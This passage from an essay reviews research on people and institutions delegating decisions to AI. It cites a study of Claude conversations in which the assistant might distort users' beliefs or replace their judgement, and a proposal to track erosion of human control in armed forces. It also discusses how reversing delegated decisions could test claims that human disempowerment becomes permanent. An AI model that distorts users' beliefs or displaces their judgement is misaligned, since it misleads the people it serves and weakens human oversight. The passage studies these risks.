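Researchers have begun to measure delegation to AI, though mostly by individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or replace their judgement. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, including some in which users appeared to send AI-written messages about personal decisions word for word. In conversations that users had rated, the potential for such harm rose over time, but the researchers couldn't tell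 why. This work does not measure whether an institution such as a bank or an army could take back a decision it had delegated.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes tracking human control in armed forces over time, because a series of small losses might go unnoticed until people had already ceded authority. It also calls for a clear definition of disempowerment, without which nobody could agree on what to track. Even with both, if restoration times grew from two days to two weeks, Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably call that a problem for regulators to fix, while Kulveit and colleagues could see it as the trend they predicted. A joint attempt by several competing firms to take a decision back would be more informative. The claim that competition makes delegation permanent would be much weaker if they succeeded within a year, and considerably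 stronger if they failed despite wanting to go back and having the money to do it.
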